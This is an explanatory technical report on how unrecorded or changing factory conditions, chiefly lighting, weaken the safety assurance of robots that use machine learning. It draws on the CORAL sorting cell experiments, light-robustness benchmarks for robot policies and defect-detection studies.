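# Environmental uncertainty in production cells and the assurance of robots that use machine learning

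## The production cell and what its designers cannot know

A production cell is a bounded work area in a factory. It holds one or more robots with their tools, sensors, parts and safeguards, and people enter it to work beside the machines or tend them. Engineers specify, test and approve a cell before it goes into operation, in a period called design time. They have to make assumptions about the surroundings, such as how bright the hall will be, which parts will arrive and how the operator will move. Environmental uncertainty is what the engineers do not know about those surroundings, including how the surroundings will change.

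The difficulty is old in automation, but it is harder to deal with when part of the robot's software gets its behaviour from training data. An object detector, for example, can work very well on images like those in its training set and fail on others, and an engineer cannot tell from its code which conditions will make it fail.

The International Federation of Robotics (2026), in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, put the number of industrial robots at five million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year. According to *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), most robots that handle objects still follow fixed scripts of positions, which fail easily when the surroundings change, and learned control remains mostly in laboratories. The same paper describes a trial of about five hours and ten minutes on a working electric-motor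 line. That is less than one ordinary shift, so the trial could hardly have covered a new crew, an ageing lamp or a change of season.

### A sorting cell in Bolzano

CORAL is a demonstration cell at Fraunhofer Italia, a research institute in Bolzano. A robotic arm and a human operator sort objects from a conveyor belt into boxes. According to Fraunhofer Italia's *CORAL* page, the aim is for the robot to learn a new sorting task by imitating the operator, without a programmer.

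Rimawi (2025), in *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the fullest account of how it works. A camera above the belt takes a picture, and a detector cuts the object out of its background. A classifier then receives the object's colour histogram, a tally of how much of each colour the picture contains, and returns three probabilities that add up to one, for the red, the green and the blue box. If the largest probability reaches a threshold K, the arm places the object. If it falls short, the operator does the job by hand, a depth sensor follows the operator's arm to register the chosen box, and the classifier updates itself from the example. For n boxes the threshold is

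K = 1/n + 0.5 × 10^−(⌊log₁₀ n⌋ + 1)

which for three boxes comes to 0.333 + 0.05, or about 0.38. Rimawi explains that this margin keeps the system from stalling on near ties. It does little else. The largest of three probabilities that add up to one can never fall below 0.333, so the arm acts on almost any picture that leans even slightly towards one box, whether or not the lean is right.

Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, point out that poor classification can make the arm move in a way the operator does not expect, and that the resulting contact can injure. Two kinds of safeguard are common. Camilli, Felderer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI*, describe the first, speed and separation monitoring, for this cell. The control system continuously checks the gap between person and robot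 and maintains a protective distance, which is the separation the robot needs to stop before contact. This distance grows as the robot moves faster. The second, power and force limiting, allows contact but keeps its force below the level that injures.

How much harm a wrong output can do therefore depends on the learned component's role in the cell. If it only chooses the box, an error sends the arm along an unexpected path, but the separation monitoring is still in place to protect the operator. Adigun and colleagues also simulate a version in which a neural network detects the operator's hands and feeds the braking mechanism, so the safeguard itself fails if the network misses a hand.

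Rimawi's table of components shows how the cell's surroundings can affect its software. The controller depends on the classifier, the classifier on the detector, the detector on the camera, and the camera on the lights. A dead lamp can therefore cause a sorting error even if nobody has changed the software.

### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance means giving justified confidence that a system meets its requirements, here mainly safety. This was comparatively easy for most of the history of industrial robots. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, recall that factories used to keep robots in closed workplaces, so engineers had to prove only that the isolation worked and could leave the robot's own technology largely out of the argument. Engineers cannot rely on isolation when an operator shares a belt with the arm.

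Assurance usually produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. *Safe AI* (2022) cites a definition it describes as widely quoted, which ends with the words "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives a definition with nearly the same ending for the assurance case, the broader form that can also cover properties such as security. A safety case for a cell in bright light therefore does not show that the same cell is safe in the dark, even if its hardware and software are unchanged.

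Assurance depends more on the environment when a robot has learned components, because the kind of evidence changes. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that assuring them will require statistical arguments about the remaining failure rate, unlike earlier approaches for traditional software. A failure rate is measured over a particular population of inputs, so it may no longer apply if that population changes. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) argues that confidence in a safety argument must therefore change over time. It takes its test of validity from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, which requires every claim to be supported by evidence and the evidence itself to be valid.

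Eder and colleagues write that traditional assurance assumes that the system is in its final form when assessors see it, and that they can predict and analyse every operating condition beforehand. CORAL violates the first assumption because its classifier keeps learning during operation. A factory hall undermines the second, even for a component whose training ended long ago.

### Who fixes the design

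No single party decides what a cell is. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) treats the robot alone as "partly completed machinery" in part 1 of its robot safety standard, ISO 10218, and the robot maker is responsible for it. An integrator then adds the gripper, belt, sensors and safeguards to make a working application, which part 2 covers. The factory that buys the cell runs it, and the American version of the standard has a separate part 3 for users, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ISO also states that engineers can validate only a whole application as collaborative, not a robot by itself.

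Knowledge of the surroundings does not follow this division neatly. The robot maker can measure how fast the arm stops but has never seen the hall. The integrator knows the hall only from drawings and a few weeks of commissioning. The factory's own staff know about the skylight and the temporary workers in August, but may not know that either affects a colour histogram. ISO's list of stakeholders has no separate entry for whoever trained the vision model.

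ISO (2025) observes in part 2 of the standard that the sources of hazards are often unique to each application and that a complete list is impossible. Part 2 has clauses on environmental conditions and lighting, under the heading of assembly, installation and commissioning. Its published scope extends to intended use and to specified misuse that is "reasonably foreseeable by the integrator" (ISO, 2025). Much therefore depends on what the integrator could foresee during one phase of the cell's life.

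### Unrecorded conditions and outdated records

In a paper on a method for finding dangerous conditions in simulation, Adigun and colleagues mention in passing that the factors of a production environment are "usually partially known during the design stages and may also change". Incomplete knowledge and change are two problems worth treating separately.

An unrecorded condition is something that was true of the hall from the beginning and affected the learned component, but that nobody wrote down. Suppose that the sun reaches the belt through a skylight on clear afternoons, and that the integrator commissioned CORAL in a cloudy week. An outdated record is one that was correct when it was made but no longer is. Suppose that the integrator measured the light on the belt correctly, entered the figure in the safety case and tested the camera at that figure. Two years later the lamps have dimmed,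 so the figure is wrong although nobody made a mistake.

Designers can find more of the unrecorded conditions before start-up by asking the staff, measuring over a longer period or simulating unusual cases. These methods would not have helped with the record of the lamps, which was correct when it was made. Only repeated measurements, or a person with the duty to report when a lamp changes, can catch that kind of error. The two problems can also combine when a condition that nobody recorded is harmless at first and then shifts. This is the worst case, because nobody can notice the change without an earlier value to compare.

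Both concern environmental assumptions, which are statements about the surroundings that must be true for the safety case to hold, whether or not anybody wrote them down. Engineers need a quantity to write one down usefully. Adigun and colleagues use the term "domain feature" for a measurable property of the surroundings that affects a learned component. Their examples include workplace illuminance (perhaps between 100 and 10,000 lux), background colour and camera position. The choice of range is itself an assumption. Camilli and colleagues make this point about luminance, whose interval depends on what the modeller supposes about the future production environment. People are even harder to describe with ranges, and Adigun and colleagues report a substantial lack of information about them before production starts, even for simple applications.

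### Three kinds of uncertainty

Engineers also sort uncertainty by its source. Gansch and Adee, researchers at Robert Bosch, distinguish three kinds in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2020). They wrote about automated driving but define each kind by its relation to the designers' model of the world, so the scheme also applies to a factory.

Aleatory uncertainty is random variation within the model. In the sorting cell, a shiny part lands on the belt at a slightly different angle each time, and the glare in the picture varies with it. The designers can describe this variation with a probability distribution, but for a given model, more data will not remove it.

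Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that the designers are aware of. For example, they may know that the operator sometimes reaches across the belt but not how often. A week of observation would narrow the estimate, and a month would narrow it further.

Ontological uncertainty means that the model leaves out something relevant altogether. For example, a supplier might start delivering parts in clear plastic film. The designers' documents never mentioned wrapped parts, so they contained no estimate, right or wrong, of the share of parts that would be wrapped.

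Gansch and Adee use a small calculation to show how an analysis can at least allow for objects that the designers did not foresee. In their example, a vision system is designed to recognize only cars and pedestrians. The analysts assign probabilities of 0.6 to a car, 0.3 to a pedestrian and 0.1 to an object of unknown type. They assume that the system reports "none" for 4.5% of cars, 4.5% of pedestrians and 70% of unknown objects. The system then reports "none" in about 11% of cases, and in more than 60% of those the object is of an unknown type. This share is approximate because the row for unknown objects in their table adds up to 0.9 instead of 1. An output of "none" is therefore a useful hint that the model is incomplete. CORAL's classifier has no such output. Its three probabilities must add up to one, so a yellow part goes into the red, green or blue box unless the scores are within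 a few points of a tie.

Gansch and Adee admit that the boundaries between these kinds of uncertainty are not sharp. As a rule of thumb, they relate epistemic uncertainty to a model's accuracy and ontological uncertainty to its correctness, and they use the engineers' surprise as a rough guide to telling them apart. *An Autonomous Adaptive Learning System for Robotic Grasping in the Circular Factory* (2026) uses only two kinds, and classes both objects new to the robot and shifts between training and deployment as epistemic uncertainty. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1* also uses two kinds but treats awareness as a separate scale, which runs from a known gap through unawareness to an inability to become aware. It classes human behaviour as random, which seems too hasty for a factory, where the same few people work at the same station for months and an observer could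 learn their habits. The awareness scale may matter most for assurance, but where an uncertainty falls on it depends on whom one asks. For example, the cleaner knew the skylight well, although it was missing from the integrator's model.

### Four responses

Gansch and Adee list four things that engineers can do about uncertainty: prevent it, remove it, tolerate it or forecast it.

Prevention keeps uncertainty out of the system, through simple architectures or through limits on the conditions in which the system may operate. For example, an opaque hood with its own lamp could cover CORAL's belt so that light from the skylight no longer matters. Gansch and Adee would try prevention first because it makes further measures unnecessary. Prevention can also achieve more in a cell than on a road, which can't be enclosed in this way.

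Removal turns unknowns into knowns. Engineers can do this through safety analysis during development and by monitoring the system in the field after release. For the sorting cell, they might keep every picture on which the classifier's confidence fell below its threshold and review them once a week.

A tolerant system keeps working safely when some uncertainty remains. Gansch and Adee mention sensors with overlapping fields of view and learned components that report their own uncertainty. CORAL's threshold provides weak tolerance. A runtime monitor checks the system during operation and can slow it, stop it or call a person. It provides stronger tolerance if it does not rely on the same camera.

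Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty is left and how much is still to come. It supports the release decision, when somebody has to argue that what remains unknown is small enough.

The responses do not suit all three kinds of uncertainty equally. Gansch and Adee argue that tolerance hardly helps against ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know, and they recommend removal during use instead. But removal during use means that engineers learn of the wrapped part or the low sun only after the cell has encountered it, and in a shared workplace the operator is standing next to the arm in the meantime. This is a strong reason to want at least one safeguard that does not depend on the learned component.

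### Distribution shift

A little notation makes the trouble with test results exact. Let x be an input to the learned component, for instance one picture of the belt. Let ℓ(x) equal 1 if the component's output for x is wrong in a way that matters for safety, and 0 if not. The engineers draw their test pictures from some distribution p(x), which says how likely each picture is under the test conditions. What their test estimates is

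R_p = ∫ ℓ(x) p(x) dx,

the failure rate under p. In operation at time t the pictures come from another distribution, q_t(x), and the rate that concerns the operator is

R_t = ∫ ℓ(x) q_t(x) dx.

Distribution shift is a difference between p and q_t. Without it, the test result still applies. A shift can make R_t higher or lower than the test result, and the test alone is not enough to determine which.

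Suppose that a team tests the component on 3,000 independent pictures, all from the day shift, and finds no dangerous error. By a standard statistical rule, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The factory then adds an evening shift, which accounts for 30% of the pictures, and the component fails on 5% of the evening pictures because the lamps are different. Even if the daytime rate is at the limit of 0.1%, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 1.6%, which is about sixteen times the claimed bound. Testing on 300,000 daytime pictures would have tightened the bound without revealing the failure rate in the evening.

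The size of the shift does limit the damage. Since ℓ(x) is never more than 1, R_t and R_p cannot differ by more than ½∫|q_t(x) − p(x)| dx, which is 0.3 in this example if evening pictures never look like daytime ones. The actual rise was about 0.015. Within that limit, the damage depends on how well the component handles the new pictures, so a small shift where the component is weak can be more dangerous than a large one it copes with.

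If a condition was never recorded, q_0, the distribution on the first day of operation, already differs from p. If the record is outdated, q_0 was close to p but q_t has since moved away from it. This can happen even when every condition is familiar, because the operating profile, meaning how often each kind of condition occurs in actual use, can change, as when a factory doubles its night work. Of the three kinds of uncertainty, random variation is the spread of p itself, lack of knowledge includes the error from using a finite number of test pictures, and whatever the designers' model leaves out is among the inputs to which their p assigns zero probability.

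This picture leaves out two ways that ℓ can change. First, the right answer can change without any shift in the inputs x, for example when the factory decides that green parts now belong in the blue box. Second, CORAL's classifier updates itself from the operator's demonstrations, so its ℓ also changes with t. A test result for such a component goes out of date even if nothing else in the hall changes.

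### Assumptions that only the training set holds

An inspector can find most of a fixed script's assumptions by reading it. If the script sends the gripper to a certain point at a certain height, it assumes that a part will be there. A learned component makes the same sort of assumptions, but they are implicit in its training data, often in what the data leaves out.

Suppose an engineer collects 2,000 pictures for a sorting cell like CORAL between nine and four on two working days. The requirement is to "sort by colour" and does not specify the lighting. But all the pictures contain a mixture of lamplight and daylight, and so do the colour histograms that the classifier uses. Following normal practice, the engineer shuffles the pictures, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest, so the training and test pictures come from the same two days. The classifier scores well,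 and the score goes into the safety case as evidence that it sorts by colour, although the test covered only daytime conditions.

The assumption that the cell works only by day took effect when the engineer went home at four. Yet no document in this story contains a false statement, and a reviewer who checks each claim against its evidence may find nothing to object to.

Light is the easiest example, but the pictures may also all show a new belt, a clean lens, parts from one supplier and the hands of one colleague who volunteered. Rimawi advises that a dataset for simulating such a sorter should include the objects that "are or will be used" when it runs, which is sensible but only partly possible for future objects. The engineer can record the circumstances of each picture when it is taken, such as the hour, the illuminance, the lamp type, the batch of parts and the person at the belt. A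 reviewer can then at least see if every picture was taken on the day shift.

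## How changes in light affect robot vision

Two pictures of the same part on the same belt can differ in almost every pixel if one is taken during the day shift and the other during the night shift. Light from a lamp or a window falls on the part, the part reflects some of it, and the camera converts the light that reaches it into numbers. The model computes an output from those numbers, and the robot moves accordingly. It helps to trace a change in light through these stages in order, because what happens at one stage limits what the next can correct.

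### From the lamp to the picture

Daylight varies in brightness, colour and direction over a day, and a passing cloud can change it in seconds. When a lamp fails, the cell darkens at once and shadows appear where the lamp's light used to fall. An ageing lamp dims over months, usually too slowly for staff to notice. Neighbouring machines can add intermittent light, such as welding flashes or an orange warning beacon.

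How much changes in light affect robot vision depends on the surface of the part. A matt surface scatters light in all directions, so it mostly just becomes brighter or darker. A polished surface acts partly as a mirror, with a bright spot that moves whenever the lamp or the part moves and often has the colour of the lamp instead of the part. The robot's arm and the operator also cast moving shadows on the belt.

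Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*, studied how light and viewing angle affect the visibility of small defects. They photographed 999 objects from 12 angles under 10 lighting settings, which gave 119,880 pictures. A scratch that shows up in direct light may vanish in diffuse light or from another side. The team then trained detection networks on parts of the collection and kept only the defect pictures in which a network found the defect that people had marked, with reasonable overlap and confidence. About 75% passed on average. A better network might find some of the defects in the remaining quarter, but no network can find a defect that leaves no trace in the picture.

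A simplified formula describes what the camera does with the light that reaches it. For one pixel and one colour channel, the stored value is roughly

I = min(I_max, g · (t · E · ρ + n)),

where E is the amount of light of that colour falling on the part, ρ is the share that the part reflects towards the camera, t is the exposure time, n is noise, g is the gain (an amplification of the signal) and I_max is the largest value that the camera can store, often 255.

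Suppose a green part reflects 60% of green light and 20% of red and blue light. Under white light, its green value is three times its red value. If a beacon triples the red light on the belt, the two values become equal and the part looks yellow. A classifier that receives only a colour histogram, as in the CORAL sorting cell, has no other information to identify the part.

Too much light destroys colour in a different way. If the same part normally gives red, green and blue values of 60, 180 and 60, all three would exceed 255 with five times the light and the same exposure. The camera would then store 255 for each, and the part would look white. This is called saturation, and later processing cannot recover the lost colour.

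Dim light makes camera images noisier. Photons arrive at random, and the random variation grows only with the square root of the amount of light, so cutting the light to a quarter halves the signal-to-noise ratio. The camera can compensate by raising the gain, which also amplifies the noise, or by lengthening the exposure, which blurs moving parts. On a belt that runs at 0.2 metres per second, a part travels 2 mm during a 10-millisecond exposure and 8 mm during a 40-millisecond exposure. A camera with automatic exposure may therefore deliver images of normal brightness while the lamps dim and image quality declines.

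### Sensors that need the lamps and sensors that do not

Ordinary colour cameras depend entirely on ambient light. So do most stereo cameras, which work out distance by comparing two images and also need visible texture on the surface. Many depth sensors and all laser scanners emit their own light, so they can work in a dark hall, but strong sunlight can interfere with them because it contains the infrared light they commonly use. Force sensors and the encoders that measure the robot's joint angles do not depend on ambient light.

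CORAL has both a colour camera and a depth sensor. The depth sensor, which tracks the operator, is a Kinect (Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues, 2023, *GResilience*). In Rimawi's table of components, the colour camera depends on the lamps but the depth sensor does not. A failed lamp could therefore disrupt the sorting while the tracking continues. Low sun through a skylight might affect both sorting and tracking, or only tracking.

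If a cell's safeguards use only laser scanners and force limits, they still work when the lamps fail. But if a neural network finds the operator's hands in ordinary camera pictures, as in the simulated version of the cell by Adigun and colleagues, a lamp failure can degrade both the robot's performance of its task and the operator's protection.

### Switching off the lamps at CORAL

When a change in light alters the image, the model's output can stay correct, lose confidence, or be wrong with high confidence. At CORAL, the object goes to the operator if confidence is low, but the arm moves to the wrong box if the model is wrong with high confidence. Before running any trials, Rimawi and colleagues expected that a loss of light could make the robot drop or misclassify objects.

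Rimawi, Todescato and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems*, then tried it on the real machine. The classifier started with no training and learned from the operator, who sorted red, green and blue objects that arrived in equal numbers. The operator takes over when the classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. The researchers found that a threshold of 0.33 left two colours with almost the same probability and that 0.50 made the training too long, so they chose 0.40, slightly above the 0.38 that Rimawi's later formula gives.

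They measured performance over the last five objects, updating the result after each new one. An object scored 1 if the robot sorted it without the operator correcting the result, and 0 if the operator had to act. The autonomous classification ratio is the sum of these scores divided by five. The researchers took the lowest ratio during normal running as the limit of acceptable performance. This limit was also 0.40, but here it means two objects out of five, not a level of classifier confidence.

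After 34 objects of normal running, the researchers switched off the lamps above the belt. The ratio fell to zero, meaning that for at least five objects in a row, either no box reached a probability of 0.40 or the operator had to correct the robot. This probably happened because dim light shifts all the histograms towards the dark end, so parts of different colours produce nearly the same input. The operator went on sorting, the classifier learned from the dim pictures, and the ratio recovered, so those pictures must still have contained some colour information.

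The operator had to act 44 times over the 82 objects of this phase. The ratio was below the limit for 23 objects and above it for 59. This makes the result look better than it was, because the limit is so low that a cell can count as recovered under this rule while the operator still sorts three of every five objects.

When the researchers switched the lamps back on, the ratio dropped sharply again. The classifier had first learned under this same light but had since adapted to the dim pictures, so the operator had to teach it again before it ran steadily. Replacing a dead lamp in such a cell would presumably cause the same disruption.

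The experiment measured autonomy, not the risk of injury. The researchers did not report distances between arm and operator, contact forces or near misses. The ratio does not fully measure correct sorting either, since a misplaced object counts as a success if the operator overlooks it. The results still give some reason for concern. In the dissertation's account of what appears to be the same run, the operator's share of the actions rose from 21% before the lamps went off to 47% afterwards. The 2024 paper's figure is 44 in 82, or 54%, and neither account explains the difference. On either figure, the operator reached towards the belt more than twice as often, and did so when the classifier was least reliable. Whether this makes an injury more likely depends on the safeguards, which the experiment did not test.

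### Trials without recovery

Rimawi reports four trials on the real robot, each with the lamps switched off and later on again. The trials differed in how the system decided who should handle the next object while performance was poor. One trial used only the confidence threshold. The other three added a decision rule that weighed running time, carbon emissions and the number of human actions. One rule combined these in a weighted score. Another treated the choice as a game between two players, one aiming for fast recovery and the other for low emissions. The third used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take.

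| Decision rule | Recovered with lamps off | Recovered after lamps came back | Robot's share of actions: before, lamps off, lamps back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | Yes | Yes | 79%, 53%, 49% |
| Weighted score | No | No | 87%, 76%, 39% |
| Two-player game | Yes | Yes | 84%, 74%, 43% |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | No | 77%, 91%, 58% |

Rimawi argues that the weighted score failed because long training on disrupted data left the classifier unfit for either kind of light. That is plausible, but each rule had only one real trial, so the differences could also be partly due to chance.

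The added rules could have the arm act, so a high share for the robot in the last column does not necessarily mean that the classifier improved. With the weighted score, the robot handled 76% of the objects in dim light, but the system never met the criterion for recovery. None of the quantities in these rules represents danger to the operator, so a rule that saves human effort by letting the arm act on doubtful classifications may do well on all of them and still be a poor choice in a shared workspace.

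Rimawi also simulated each rule a hundred times, using a filter to darken recorded pictures. The disrupted phase lasted an average of 138 objects with the threshold alone, 122 with the weighted score, 118 with the game and 115 with reinforcement learning. The simulation included many more runs than the real trials, but the filter may not reproduce the noise, blur and shadows that occur when the lamps over a real belt go out.

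### Learning during operation and forgetting

The second collapse at CORAL is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned before as it learns new material. A classifier that updates itself after every object is especially prone to this, because recent pictures shift its parameters away from the values that suited older ones.

Rimawi tested repeated switches between normal and disrupted conditions. He divided the number of times the five-object ratio was below the acceptable limit by the number of times it was at or above it. With the threshold alone, the result was 0.35 after the first change and 0.36 after the second, but 1.6 after the third and 1.4 after the fourth, which means the ratio was then below the limit more often than not. With the reinforcement learning rule used throughout, the figures were 0.04, 0.05, 0.17 and 0.03. This is much steadier, though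 the same reservation about what the ratio measures applies.

In a hall with windows, the light changes like this every morning and evening. If the results carry over, a cell that learns continuously might have to relearn its task twice a day, and might get worse at it over time. A classifier whose training ended before start-up would not forget anything, but it would not adapt to the evening light either.

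Continuous learning also makes a test result harder to interpret. Suppose that an assessor tests CORAL in good light on Monday, a lamp fails on Tuesday and an electrician replaces it on Wednesday. By Wednesday evening the hall is the same as it was on Monday, but the classifier has kept learning and changed, which a record of the lighting alone would not show.

### Robot policies under changed light

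CORAL's classifier is a small linear model trained on a few dozen objects, so it may be unusually fragile. Vision-language-action models are much larger robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven conditions in these tasks: the layout of the objects, the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the light, the background textures and the noise in the images. For light, they changed the colour of the diffuse light, its direction, the strength of the highlights on surfaces and whether objects cast shadows. They tested ten models, and the losses under changed light ranged from 6 to 72 percentage points. The table includes five of these models.

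| Model | Cameras | Success, standard light | Success, changed light | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Fixed camera only | 76.5% | 4.4% | 72.1 |
| Nora | Fixed camera only | 87.9% | 31.0% | 56.9 |
| WorldVLA | Fixed camera only | 79.1% | 29.4% | 49.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, version without wrist camera | Fixed camera only | 95.3% | 68.2% | 27.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fixed and wrist cameras | 97.1% | 85.8% | 11.3 |

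A model's success under standard light was a poor predictor of how much it would lose when the light changed. Nora's lead over OpenVLA grew from 11 points in standard light to 27 in changed light, and the gap between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT grew from less than 2 points to almost 18.

To find out why some models coped well, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. With all cameras black, success fell to almost zero, so the models were not simply repeating memorized movements. With only the fixed camera black, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the tasks. The researchers concluded that the wrist camera, which views the object from close up, provides cues that hardly depend on the lighting.

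The black frames show how much the models can do with the wrist view alone, but not how much that view changes with the light. Comparing the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT gives more direct evidence that the wrist camera helps, since the version without it lost more than twice as many points. But the camera cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenVLA and the reduced OpenVLA-OFT both rely on a fixed camera, and one lost 72 points while the other lost 27. In a factory, a wrist camera also has the drawback that the gripper can shade the part it is about to pick up.

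### Newer policies and what the simulation leaves out

Some policies from 2026 lose far less. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) report that the success rate of their own model, w²VLA, fell from 88.6% to 87.0% under the light changes of LIBERO-Plus. They also report a fall from 96.9% to 96.1% for the model π0.5, using figures from *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026). *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) gives a success rate of 98.3% under changed light, and *RoboSeed* (2026) gives 94.9% for a policy that reaches 96.8% on the standard tasks. Two versions of a smaller model called OTTER lost more, about 5 and 6 points, in the tests by Tsagkas and colleagues.

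Models have improved, but by less than the step from OpenVLA's 4.4% to 96% suggests, because OpenVLA was the weakest of the ten models in 2025. Fei and colleagues also filtered and rebalanced the tasks after their first analysis, and on the final benchmark OpenVLA-OFT reaches 88.7% under changed light instead of 85.8%. The best models of 2025 were already above 90% there. As for the losses of one or two points, *DIVA* (2026) counts 1,142 light variants out of 10,030, with one run of each. Even with 1,142 runs, chance alone can easily produce a difference of about one point, so π0.5 may have lost nothing.

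The two models in the comparison by Tsagkas and colleagues also have advantages that a factory may not be able to copy. π0.5 has 3.3 billion parameters and had already been trained extensively on robot data. In this test, w²VLA got the positions of the relevant objects directly from the simulator, because some simulated objects do not look like the things the instructions name. A change in light therefore could not affect that part of its input, whereas on a real conveyor belt the model would have to find the objects in the camera image.

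Another limitation is that LIBERO-Plus tests changes in light separately from changes in image quality, such as blur. In a real cell, a dead lamp affects both, because a camera produces noisier or blurrier images in dim light. π0.5 lost only about one point when the light changed but about ten when the images were degraded. Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs for each, and found that the pairs consistently reduced performance more than their separate effects would predict. An estimated loss of one or two points is therefore probably too low for a cell with failed lamps.

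Like the autonomy ratio at CORAL, these task success rates don't show how dangerous a failure was. The benchmark counts a failed attempt the same way whether the arm stopped short of the object or swept across the table, though the sweep could injure a person standing beside the robot.

### Inspection under unfamiliar light

Many production cells use a camera to look for defects. The usual model is an anomaly detector, which learns only from pictures of undamaged parts and flags whatever deviates from them. An unfamiliar shadow is also a deviation, so the detector can easily mistake a change in light for damage.

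*Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023) documents how changes in lighting and other conditions affect defect detection, using AeBAD, a collection of pictures of aero-engine blades. Its test set for single blades has separate groups for familiar conditions, new backgrounds, new lighting and new viewpoints. When the conditions shifted, two established detectors, PatchCore and ReverseDistillation, marked sound regions of the blades as defective. In a production cell, such errors would waste good parts or lead staff to stop trusting the alarm.

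MVTec AD 2 is a newer dataset than MVTec AD and contains eight kinds of object, including cans, fabric, rice and glass vials. According to *SuperAD* (2025), each kind appears under at least four lighting conditions. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) trained the same type of detector for both datasets and obtained an AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on MVTec AD 2. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a defective item a higher anomaly score than a sound one, so random scores would give 50%.

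The change in light may not account for all of the 36-point difference, because the two collections also contain different objects with different defects, and many of the new defects are harder to see. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, make this point about PatchCore, whose AUROC drops from 99.1% on MVTec AD to 71.0% on the AeBAD blades. Such a comparison mixes the effect of changed conditions with differences in objects, defects, image geometry and general difficulty.

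Liang and Osorio Rivera separated these effects by splitting their results on MVTec AD 2 by lighting condition. The detector scored only 68.2% under regular lighting, so about 31 of the 36 points were lost without any change in the light. Underexposure lowered the score by another 4 points. Overexposure made almost no difference, and the other lighting changes tested on most of the objects lowered it by less than 3 points. The samples were small, with 4 to 12 defect-free images per object and condition, and the results come from a single training run. The detector's ability to mark the right region declined more, with its score on a strict measure falling from 32.8% to 23.5% under one of the altered lighting conditions.

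The MVTec AD 2 dataset has two test sets that show the same scenes, one under the lighting of the training pictures and the other under a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar lighting. In *SuperADD*, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) scored 57.4% on the first set and 54.4% on the mixture, measured by F1, which falls with both false alarms and missed defects. They had prepared their detector by randomly making the training pictures up to 20% brighter or darker. Because the mixture still contains familiar lighting, the loss under unfamiliar lighting alone is probably larger than 3 points.

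The effect of light also varied widely between objects. For cans, the score fell from 11.6% to 0.4%, and for plastic wall plugs from 26.4% to 18.4%, while for rice it rose slightly. Roming and colleagues describe transparent objects as particularly sensitive to light, but their scores for vials and fruit jelly fell by less than a point. The effect also depends on the detector, since a change in light can halve one detector's performance and barely affect another's on the same scenes. In their comparison, the score of an older method, EfficientAD, fell from 15.4% to 8.0%, and *SuperAD* reports a fall of 51.1% for another, MSFlow, on a measure of localization.

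AUROC depends only on the order of the anomaly scores, which is a weakness in a factory. If dimmer light raises every part's score by the same amount, the AUROC within that lighting condition stays the same. But a production line rejects parts that score above a fixed threshold, and the higher scores could push many good parts over it. The small losses that Liang and Osorio Rivera found within each condition may therefore understate the problem on a real line. Roming and colleagues avoided this weakness in their F1 scores by setting the threshold from the training pictures and keeping it for both test sets.

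Han and colleagues show that a few new pictures can recover part of the lost performance without retraining. Their method uses up to eight pictures of sound parts taken in the new conditions, measures how these differ from one another at each position in the image, and removes that kind of variation before the detector computes its score. With eight pictures, PatchCore's AUROC rose from 68.7% to 83.6% on MVTec AD 2, but only from 64.1% to 66.3% on the AeBAD blades. The method does not separate variation caused by light from ordinary variation between sound parts, and it does not correct changes that affect all eight pictures equally. Somebody must also notice that the conditions have changed and confirm that the eight parts are sound.

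## New parts, moved cameras and ageing sensors

A production cell changes even when its lighting is steady. The factory takes on a new product, a technician knocks the camera while cleaning it, or a sensor wears. These changes can go unnoticed because a learned component's output has the same form whether or not its input resembles the training data.

### Parts that are not on the list

A classifier with a fixed list of classes gives every class a score and chooses the highest. Many classifiers turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For three classes with scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of class i is

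p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).

The table gives invented scores for three parts on a belt that leads to a red, a green and a blue box.

| Part | Scores for red, green, blue | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar red part | 4.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 92.6%, 4.6%, 2.8% |
| New yellow part | 1.5, 1.2, −1.0 | 54.9%, 40.6%, 4.5% |
| New part in silver film | −6.0, −9.0, −9.5 | 92.6%, 4.6%, 2.8% |

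With CORAL's threshold of about 0.38, the arm would put all three parts in the red box. A threshold of 0.6 would pass the yellow part to the operator, but the silver part would still go in the red box. The silver part's scores are all very low, so it resembles none of the three colours. But softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same for the silver part as for the familiar red part. The 92.6% is the probability of red assuming that the part belongs to one of the three classes, which the silver part does not.

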